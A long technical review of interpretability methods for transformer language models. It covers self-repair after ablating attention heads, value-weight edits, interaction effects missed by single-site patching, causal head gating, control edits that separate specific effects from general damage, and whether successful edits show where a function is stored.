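*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. In its experiments, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units contributed slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The experimenters changed these units in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer.

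The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed steadily with the size of the intervention, rather than staying flat and then jumping, as they should if the components were spares that switch on after a failure. For 52 of them, the contribution rose as the original signal fell. Lines fitted to three sizes of intervention also predicted the responses at two sizes in between. In the name-prediction circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved this way, and all seven counteracted the change.

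This is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't show that all self-repair is suppression. In the backup columns of the table above, the later heads' contribution could rise from 0.5 to 1.2 along a straight line. The experimenters also chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 68 might not hold for other components.

The same approach would work for value weights. One can multiply W_V by several numbers between 0 and 1 and compare the total effect with the direct effect at each. If the two stay in proportion, the response to small edits predicts the response to large ones. A sudden change in the ratio would suggest that large edits trigger a new response, whether a real backup or an abnormal reaction to distribution shift.

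Later layers also oppose earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers write partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the removed output's direction instead. This apparent repair is the normal correction with its sign reversed. The correction can't explain every case of repair, because it is absent in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

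### Repair after a weight edit

Most of these experiments changed activations. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, also edited weights. They took the ten heads in Pythia-410M that contribute most to copying the right name and rounded their query, key, value and output weights to 4-bit integers in a deliberately crude way. The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up for 68% of the drop in the heads' contribution, even though the edited heads were still active.

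Their method splits the repair into three parts: reduced suppression by heads that normally lower the logit of whatever the model is about to predict, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. When they zeroed the ten strongest copying heads in the larger GPT-2 XL, these parts contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits respectively. The 0.51 includes the effect of any MLP layers that stopped lowering the answer's logit, so not all of it is backup.

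Gupta and colleagues then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes. To see what the responding heads did, they also held those heads at their original outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in three of the models.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with normal responses | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
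|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, editing the heads removed 0.8 logits of support for the right name, but the model became very slightly better at the task. With the heads that respond to the edit held fixed, nearly all of the 0.8-logit loss returned. Looking only at the output would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the edited heads have nothing to do with name prediction.

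The largest model lost over two thirds of what the ablation removed. One reason is that it had less suppression to withdraw. The suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. The largest model's backup heads still helped, since holding them fixed made the damage worse. But Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of that help. An edit that does nothing in a small model could therefore harm a larger one with the same mechanism. These results come from one task with templated prompts, though a second model family showed a similar trend.

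### Why a null result doesn't prove a head idle

Before anyone measured self-repair, pruning experiments had shown that single heads seem to matter little. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that reads the English text, and in four of those eight cases the score improved.

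Many of the other 88 heads must have been doing something, even though removing any one of them made no detectable difference, because removing many at once hurt performance. Michel and colleagues removed heads in groups, starting with those that a gradient-based score rated least important. Without retraining, they could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. When they pruned only the heads that read the English text and kept a fifth of them, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30.

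A head that passes the single-removal test is described as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because another head may be doing the same work. A null result can also mean that the effect was too small to detect with the test set, or that the test set lacked the texts on which the head is useful.

### Why single-head effects need not add up

Suppose head A or head B alone can supply the answer. Removing one of them doesn't change the model's score, but removing both lowers it by 1.0. If the answer instead needs both heads, removing either one lowers the score by 1.0, and so does removing both. The *interaction* is the drop from removing both heads minus the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. It is 1.0 − 0 = +1.0 in the first case and 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 in the second. Experiments that remove only one head at a time can't measure it directly.

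Interactions arise wherever later computation is nonlinear, whether in the softmax of a later head, the threshold of an MLP unit, or normalisation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions also affect the score of a single head. One can score a head by patching its activation from a second prompt into the normal run, or by patching its normal activation into a run on the second prompt. The two scores would agree if the head's effect added to everything else, but they differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

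The choice between the two ways of scoring heads matters little when the two prompts are nearly the same. For grammatical agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). For name prediction with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Backup heads scored low when patched into the normal run because their interaction with the rest of the model is negative. Patching the normal activation into the other run missed heads that matter only when other heads are also active.

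The effects of editing separate heads can be far from additive. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the name-prediction circuit with their outputs on another prompt, the logit difference fell by about 4.7, but it fell by only 3.68 when they did this to all 144 heads in the model. The other 118 heads must therefore have been lowering the logit difference after the circuit's outputs were replaced.

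### What single-site patching can miss

Even a complete set of single-head experiments can leave the interaction undetermined. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why with two components, A and B, where A feeds into B. Let the numbers a and b stand for their outputs. If B's output depends on A's through b = ma + c, then patching A moves both numbers along that line. Patching B changes only b and leaves a at its normal value a₀. The experiments never reach any other combination of a and b, so one can add the term

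λ (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

to any account of how the logits depend on a and b without changing a single prediction about them. The first factor is zero whenever the experimenter patches B, and the second is zero whenever the experimenter patches A.

For example, let a₀ = 0 and b = a. One hypothesis is that the logit difference is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a).

| Intervention | a | b | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
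|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2, B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2, hold B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The hypotheses predict the same result for each of the two single-site patches. But under the second hypothesis, raising B from 0 to 3 adds 3 when A is normal and 9 after A has changed. Value-weight edits can't distinguish the hypotheses either, because editing A lets B recompute and editing B leaves A unchanged.

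Single-site patching misses more of the possible differences between hypotheses as the number of components grows. If the hypotheses are cubic polynomials and the connections are linear, it can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions along which the hypotheses could differ when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

Real connections are not perfectly linear, so single-site experiments can provide some evidence about an interaction between layers. Kadu and colleagues recorded pairs of attention layers in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction term was over ten times larger when they patched both layers than when they patched one at a time. Single-site experiments would therefore provide only weak evidence about such a term, though this doesn't show that the models contain one.

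To find out, they ran the two missing interventions on the inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 small. They measured how much changing the mover head's output altered the logit difference, first with the inhibition head intact and then with its output replaced. If Y(u, v) is the logit difference with replacements u and v, and 0 means the normal output, the change in the mover's effect is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

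In the median run, the change was 2.62% of the mover's typical effect, measured as a root mean square over the tested replacements. Single replacements could have a larger effect, with a median worst case of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change. Its comparison with unrelated control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' changes were too close to numerical rounding error. For this reason, Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory.

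The two heads' effects on the logits are therefore nearly additive, but only when the experimenter fixes what the mover writes. An inhibition head works by changing where the mover attends, and fixing the mover's output blocks this effect. After an edit to the inhibition head's value weights, the mover would recompute its output and might write "John" and "Mary" about equally. Removing the mover would then have little effect on the logit difference. The 2.62% figure does not indicate how much the mover's importance would change in that case.

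### Gating all heads together

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, since 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead use gradient descent to adjust all heads at once. They multiply each head's averaged values by a gate g between 0 and 1, just before the output weights, and leave the model's own weights unchanged:

g (Σ_j A_ij x_j) W_V W_O

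Multiplying a head's output by g is the same as replacing W_V with g W_V, if the head has no value bias and doesn't share its value weights. In the Llama 3 models that Nam and colleagues tested, heads share value weights, so the equivalent edit is to multiply the head's slice of the output weights by g.

The gates are trained to make the correct text as likely as possible. A gate near 1 could mean either that the head is useful or that its gate makes no difference. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues continue the training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays high both times, *interfering* if it stays low both times, and *irrelevant* if it follows the push.

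Researchers fitted gates to four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. Closing the gates of facilitating heads or opening those of interfering heads made the correct answers less likely, as expected from the heads' labels.

But the labels often changed from one seed to the next, even with the same model and task. On the syntax questions, 68 to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, depending on the model, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. The labels were more stable on mathematics, where 18 to 38% of heads were facilitating in all ten fits. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

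An "irrelevant" head is therefore one that the model doesn't need, given the other gates in that fit. The head may still contribute in the intact model, and the model may need it with the gates from another fit. Repeating the fit and recording which heads' gates close in the same fits would show which heads can replace each other. Editing the value weights of those heads as a group would be a better test than editing each head alone.

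## Controls that separate a specific effect from general damage

The fourth premise of the argument from a value-weight edit is that the edit's effect is specific to the behaviour under study rather than part of general damage to the model. Testing this requires comparison edits, comparison tasks and a measure that can distinguish the two.

*CircuitLens* (2026) searched a model's 784 heads for ones that matter to reasoning. It compared how much ablating each head raised the loss on reasoning problems and on trivial ones, giving the trivial ones half weight. Head 3 in the first layer scored 4.8 times as high as the runner-up. But ablating it caused extreme losses on both kinds of problem, so the researchers concluded that it was a bottleneck for everything the model does and excluded it.

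### Checking that the edit changes the intended head

Controls don't help if the edit changes the wrong part of the model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a mistake in existing research code that was supposed to ablate one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by setting that head's 64 channels to zero. The code zeroed 64 channels in the attention layer's output, after the output weights had already mixed all the heads together.

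Suppose a layer has two heads, which write 1.8(1, −1) and 1.1(1, 1), so the layer's output is their sum, (2.9, −0.7). Removing the first head leaves (1.1, 1.1). Setting the first channel of the layer's output to zero instead leaves (0, −0.7), because it removes the first component of what each head wrote and keeps the second.

Huang ablated every head on a copying task, once with the faulty code and once with the corrected code. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common. The faulty code still produces a plausible-looking ranking, so the results alone would not reveal the error. Huang's corrected code first checks that an ablation zeroes only the chosen head's slice of the input to the output weights and that removing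 the ablation restores the original output.

Software often stores the query, key and value weights together in one matrix, and the layout differs between models. The usual code for GPT-2 stores the query weights of all heads first, then all the key weights, then all the value weights. The usual code for Pythia groups the weights by head instead. A value-weight edit written for one layout can change the wrong weights in the other without producing an error message.

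Basavaraj and Kumar guard against layout errors by recomputing each head's averaged values from the recorded attention pattern and value vectors. They compare the result with what reaches the output weights and reject the run if the relative error exceeds 0.01. In Pythia-160M, the correct layout gave an error of 0.0002, while reversing or shifting the heads, or omitting a transpose, gave errors between 1.39 and 1.50. Passing the test shows that the recorded numbers belong to the right heads, but not that they have been interpreted correctly. The test covers three layers and one document per run.

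A value-weight edit allows a stricter check, because the formula x̄_i D W_O exactly predicts the change in what the head writes. One can compare this prediction with the measured change at every position, and confirm that the other heads in the layer write the same output as before.

### Measures that can still move

In Huang's copying task, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of 200 examples right. It got none right in a second task, which was to add two numbers between 1 and 20.

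Accuracy is a poor measure on both tasks. It is already at its floor on arithmetic, so no ablation can lower it, and it is so near its ceiling on copying that an ablation can do a lot of damage before any answer changes. For example, if the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other word overtakes it, accuracy stays the same, although the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which started at −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic and could fall on either task.

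Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend continuous measures for exploring a model, though they accept accuracy for a final test, where it may only matter whether the model gets the answer right. Log-probability also has a ceiling. Once the right answer has a probability close to 1, raising its logit further barely increases its log-probability, while the logit difference keeps rising.

### Other heads and held-out data

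If someone ablates 144 heads and picks the five with the largest effects, some will be there partly by luck, and their effects on the same data will look too large. Huang therefore chose five heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability on the held-out half by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474.

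For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, but none of the chosen heads themselves. Their average was 0.051. The second comparison matters because four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. If k of B control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

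p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

No set of either kind matched the chosen five, so p was about 0.001 in both comparisons.

This test is easier to pass than it seems. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five on one half were bound to be near the top on the other. The control heads were not selected for large effects, so nearly any stable top five would beat them. The result shows that the heads have repeatable and unequal effects on this task, but it provides little evidence about what they do.

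The choice of heads supports the same point. Huang's five are heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that the five heads in GPT-2 small that score highest on the usual attention test for induction are all in layers 5 to 7. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had earlier confirmed two of these, head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, on repeated random tokens. None of them is among Huang's five, and Huang does not claim that the chosen heads perform induction. Early heads may matter because every later layer depends on them, while an induction head may score low because other heads can do the same work.

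Controls are more informative when the researcher selects heads by something other than the effect being tested. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* selected the five induction heads by where they attend. Ablating them destroyed 60.8% of copying, as mentioned earlier, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads per layer destroyed a median of 0.5%. The loss on the repeated half of the text rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, while the loss on the first half, where there is nothing to copy, stayed at about 12.5. On ordinary text, the loss rose by only 0.09 nats. Together, these results are good evidence that the damage was specific to copying.

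Results from GPT-Neo-125M show why the controls are necessary. Ablating a group of 32 heads that included its induction heads destroyed all of the copying. But ablating random sets of 32 heads from outside the group destroyed a median of 63.5%, and ablating sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1%. In GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, both kinds of control for the corresponding group destroyed less than 3%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* suggests that GPT-Neo is fragile because a single dimension holds 43% of the variance in its residual stream, and does not count the GPT-Neo result as evidence about induction.

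### Tasks that should not change

Huang also tested whether the chosen heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Ablating them caused a drop on copying that was 0.139 nats larger than the drop on arithmetic, so the arithmetic drop must have been about 0.273 nats. Two thirds of the effect on copying was therefore not specific to copying. For random sets of heads, the difference between the tasks averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that the chosen heads' difference had a p-value of 0.078.

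Before seeing any further results, Huang committed to a single rerun on GPT-2 small with 500 examples per task. The chosen heads again beat both sets of controls on copying, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). There is therefore good evidence for task specificity in DistilGPT2 but very little in GPT-2 small.

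Arithmetic may have been a poor comparison. GPT-2 small cannot add, so a drop in log-probability can't mean that the ablation damaged its ability to add. It might only mean that the model assigns less probability to numbers after an equals sign. A loss of 0.1 nats also may not mean the same thing on a task where the log-probability starts at −7.44 as on one where it starts at −0.83. A task that the model does well without copying, such as grammatical agreement, would be a better comparison.

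Even a model that passes several such tests may have lost other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added directions to the residual streams of four chat models to change behaviours such as flattery. Raj chose strengths that, after allowing for sampling error, lowered scores by at most 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Accuracy on mathematical word problems, which were not among the three, fell by an average of 10.24 points. That test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 conditions individually showed a clear drop.

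The edits also kept their intended effects on new data more reliably than they stayed within the limits on damage. With a limit of 1 point, Raj found 24 usable settings. On held-out data, 23 of them still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Some of the failures may reflect the cautious confidence bounds rather than real damage. Held-out data is still needed to show that an edit is harmless elsewhere, just as it is to show that the edit works.

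### Edits of equal size

A large enough change in almost any direction will damage a model's performance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a linguistic property from a model's internal vectors to see whether predictions get worse. To account for general damage, it includes a control that removes the same number of random directions instead.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated these experiments on BERT, which predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any directions were removed. The older removal method deleted between 240 and 779 directions, while the newer mean projection method deleted between 12 and 45. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal.

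| Property removed | Older method | Same number at random | Mean projection | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed word classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad word classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the older method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the large drops in accuracy are not evidence about grammar. The newer method caused much smaller drops, but they are better evidence because random removal did almost nothing.

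Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the removed property back to the model as explicit labels, which should restore accuracy if losing the property caused the drop. After mean projection, the labels raised accuracy to about 97% for all three properties. This is above the original 94.1%, so the labels supplied more information than the edit had removed. Recovery alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the missing property caused the drop.

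Removing equal numbers of directions doesn't ensure equally large changes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, match the size of the change exactly. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector Δ to the stream. Their control adds Δ with its entries shuffled, at the same place, so the added vector has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They ablated whole blocks of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing layer, so their numbers may not hold for heads in language models.

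When Kousar and Zia ablated the block that seemed most important in the smallest MambaVision model, accuracy fell by 1.13 points. A shuffled version of the change, applied at the same place, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Across all twelve blocks, the average difference between the damage from the real and shuffled changes was 0.016 points, with a 90% interval inside the ±0.10 points they had set in advance as negligible. Ranking these blocks by ablation damage mostly shows where the model is sensitive to any change of that size.

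The test can detect differences. In some layers of DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real ablation caused a drop up to 4.2 points larger than the shuffled change did. In the first layer, however, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, against 1.4 for real ablation. This shows that shuffling can do damage of its own, since it can put large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test with random sign flips, which keep the size of each channel's change, and got nearly the same average.

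The MambaVision attention blocks contribute something useful, but as with redundant heads, their contribution became visible only when several were missing. Ablating all six blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks.

Kousar and Zia also found that log-probability can mislead. When they held fixed the parts of the non-attention layers that normally depend on the image, accuracy fell by 1.1 points but the average log-probability of the right answer rose, because the model became more confident. They recommend also reporting the right answer's rank, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number.

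A similar control is possible for value-weight edits. Shuffling the stream's channels would usually give a vector that the head can't write, so the change has to happen inside the head. The freedom to choose value coordinates allows coordinates in which the rows of W_O are perpendicular and have length one, provided the rows are independent. One then replaces the edit D with DQ, where Q is a random rotation of the value coordinates. The head's write changes by

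x̄_i D Q W_O

At every position of every text, a rotated edit changes the head's output by a vector of the same length as the original change, x̄_i D W_O, but in a different direction within the subspace the head can write to. If rotated edits damage the behaviour as much as D does, the direction of the head's write doesn't explain the damage.

Two changes of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions. Rather than matching lengths, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted each control until it changed the predictions on neutral text by about the same KL divergence as the tested direction. In Qwen3-14B, adding a direction meant to reduce flattery shifted the relevant logit difference by 4.23. None of 320 random directions shifted it as much, and 95% of them shifted it by less than 2.35.

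Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so they are easy to outperform. For a stricter control, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as the positive one. Four of 320 such directions outperformed the real one, so it missed their significance threshold. But all four had cosine similarities of at least 0.80 with the real direction, so they were partly the same intervention. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities, which help readers judge how much a failed comparison means.

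A single random control isn't enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between random directions that a single draw could make a relevant feature look irrelevant. In one block of another image classifier, Swin-T, Kousar and Zia measured a difference between real and shuffled damage of 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

### How repeatable single-head effects are

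Controls can't rescue an effect that is mostly noise. Basavaraj and Kumar examined this for the narrow edit described earlier, which removes the part of a head's output along its own value vector. If y_i is the head's averaged value and v_i its own value vector, the edited output is

y_i − (y_i · v_i) v_i / ‖v_i‖²

The removed direction changes from one position to the next, so no fixed edit to the value weights is equivalent to this removal. The removal also takes out whatever earlier tokens contributed along that direction.

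They call a pretrained model's effects reliable if the rankings of its heads on two sets of documents correlate at 0.6 or higher. GPT-2 meets that standard, with the 0.80 reported earlier, but Pythia-160M (0.42) and Pythia-410M (0.53) do not. Two larger Pythia models meet it, with 0.67 and 0.63, even with half as many documents. Huang's much higher figure of 0.974 came from removing whole heads on short, uniform examples, so it is a poor guide to how repeatable a narrow edit will be on ordinary text.

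Noise limits what one can learn from comparing effects with other properties of the heads. If r_e is the reliability of the effect and r_s that of the other property, even a perfect relationship would be expected to show a correlation of only about

√(r_e r_s)

Basavaraj and Kumar tested whether the edit most affects heads whose output aligns closely with their own value vector. The correlation was 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M, −0.03 in Pythia-410M and 0.003 in the largest Pythia model tested. Given the reliability of the two measures, the highest correlation to expect in Pythia-160M was √(0.419 × 0.994) = 0.645. Noise does not adequately explain the result in the largest model, because the effects there were reliable. How closely a head's output aligns with its own value vector is therefore not a general guide to how much the model depends on the aligned part of that output.

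In a separate experiment, they trained three versions of a 50.9-million-parameter model from scratch, with eight random seeds each. The first was a standard model, the second could learn to remove the own-value part of each head's output, and the third could learn to remove a fixed random direction instead. Own-value removal lowered the final loss by 0.0029 nats relative to the standard model (p = 0.0023). The random-direction version's loss did not differ detectably from the standard model's (+0.0011 nats, p = 0.197) and was 0.0040 nats higher than the own-value version's (p = 0.0018).

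These models adapted to the removal during training, so the benefit doesn't show that removing the same part from a finished model would be harmless. The random control is also imperfect because its direction stays fixed while the own-value direction changes with every token, and because the two versions learned to remove different amounts. In later layers, the random version learned, on average, to *add* to its direction. Basavaraj and Kumar ran no random-direction control on the pretrained models, so the training result can't show that the effects measured in those models were specific to the own-value direction.

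Some variation between prompts is real rather than noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) computed the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small on name prediction. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Using more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce this variation.

A repeatable result can also be wrong. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched for the components that models use to judge text. For open-ended judgements in Gemma 3 12B, it found similar sets of components using separate halves of the data, but those sets reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour.

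### A test plan for one value-weight edit

Suppose our hypothesis is that head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small copies the token it attends to when text repeats. Each head in this model has its own value weights, so editing this head's value weights changes only its own output.

1. **Edit.** Use the weight edit that gives mean ablation: set W_V to zero and add m W_V to the value bias, where m is the average of x̄_i over a set of reference texts. The head's write at position i then changes by −(x̄_i − m) W_V W_O.
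2. **Implementation.** Confirm that the measured change matches this formula, that the attention patterns in layer 5 and the writes of its other eleven heads stay the same, and that restoring the weights restores the logits.
3. **Texts.** Use random tokens repeated once, random tokens without repetition, and sentences that test grammatical agreement. Make every choice on half of each set and keep the other half for the final measurement.
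4. **Measure.** In the repeated half, take the logit of the token the head attends to most, minus the average logit of other tokens from the same text. Record both the direct effect of the edit on this difference and the total effect. On the other texts, record the change in log-probability of the right token and the KL divergence.
5. **Controls.** Apply 999 randomly rotated versions of the edit, each changing the write by the same length at every position. Apply the original type of edit to the ten heads in layer 5 that are not among the model's five induction heads. With only ten heads, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so these show what a typical head does rather than providing a strict test.

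If the proposal is right, the real edit will directly lower the attended token's logit, relative to the other tokens, by more than nearly all of the rotated edits do. The total effect should also be larger on repeated text than on the comparison texts. If it is equally large on all of them, the head may still copy, but the edit has caused general damage and the drop in copying is poor evidence for the proposal.

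A small total effect would be only weak evidence against the claim that the head copies, because other induction heads may make up for the loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating the top five induction heads together in GPT-2 medium reduced copying by only 4.7%.

It would count against the claim that the head copies the token it attends to if, on held-out text, the edit had no larger a direct effect on that token than the rotated edits did. The confidence interval would need to be narrow enough to exclude any difference that the researcher had decided beforehand would matter. This result would mean that the head's write has no special tendency to promote the attended token, so the claim would be wrong there even if the edit made the model much worse at repeating text.

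## Whether an effective edit shows where a function is implemented

The fifth premise of the argument from a value-weight edit is that the edited head's own weights implement the function. This can be false even when an edit changes only one head, causes no abnormal activity and damages only the target behaviour. Most behaviours depend on a chain of components, and breaking the chain anywhere stops the behaviour.

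### Heads that compute and heads that relay

Suppose a model uses two heads to complete "The capital of France is". At "France", a recall head attends to its own position, and its value-output map turns France into Paris and Italy into Rome. At "is", a relay head in a later layer attends to "France" and copies whatever city is written there into the prediction. When the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the relay head also copies Paris from "Tower", where an MLP layer has written it.

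The table gives the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" after several value-weight edits.

| Edit | "The capital of France is" | "The Eiffel Tower is in" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Zero the recall head's value weights | 0 | 2 |
| Zero the relay head's value weights | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange France and Italy in what the recall head reads | −2 | 2 |
| Exchange Paris and Rome in what the relay head reads | −2 | −2 |

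On the France prompt, editing the recall head has the same effect as editing the relay head. Zeroing either one removes the answer, and exchanging two directions changes it to "Rome". Edits on this prompt alone therefore can't show which of the two heads stores the capital of France. The Eiffel Tower prompt distinguishes the two heads, because there the city reaches the relay head without passing through the recall head.

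Whether the fifth premise holds also depends on how one states the function. The relay head's weights implement "copies the city at the attended position" but not "recalls capitals". An edit that stops the model from naming capitals is compatible with both descriptions.

### Changing a fact away from where it is stored

If edits work best where a function is implemented, a successful edit is evidence of where that function is. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. It studied MLP layers, not attention heads.

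To find where the model carried a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers from the normal run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

They then used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one edit to one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

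At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that the edits nearly always worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the full explanation, because tracing also predicted little when Hase and colleagues erased facts, strengthened them or used other editing methods. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noised prompt, which is nearly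 the same task as tracing itself.

Editing one layer often overrode a fact even when tracing suggested that the model carried it somewhere else. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, namely where a normal run carries the information and where one can change the answer. On this view, a successful edit neither confirms nor refutes a claim about where the model carries the fact.

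Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful, which selects the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. The method then adds a vector to each selected head's output, based on the average difference between that head's outputs for true and false answers. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

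But the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the vectors to add, so the random heads may have received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If z is the vector that joins the averaged values of all the heads in a layer, the edit adds

(z a)(bᵀ W_O)

to the layer's output, where the optimiser chooses a and b. This is a rank-one change to the output weights, with b set to zero outside the chosen heads. The trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without any restriction on b. Edits to 16 random heads were often just as good. So were edits to 5 of 24 single heads drawn at random, none of which distinguished true from false answers well.

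The single-head result is less striking than it sounds. Setting most of b to zero restricts the edit to writing through one head's output weights, but a can still read from all 32 heads in the layer, whereas a value-weight edit could use only what that one head attends to. The selected heads also did slightly better than random ones on multiple-choice questions, so they may be somewhat connected to how the model ranks given answers, even if they have no special control over what it writes.

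Applying the same recipe to random heads is therefore not a sufficient control when the recipe suits the chosen heads. A fairer comparison uses the best edit for each alternative location. Zeroing a head avoids this problem because there is nothing to optimise, but it can't distinguish a recall head from a relay head.

### Transplanting weights from a trained model

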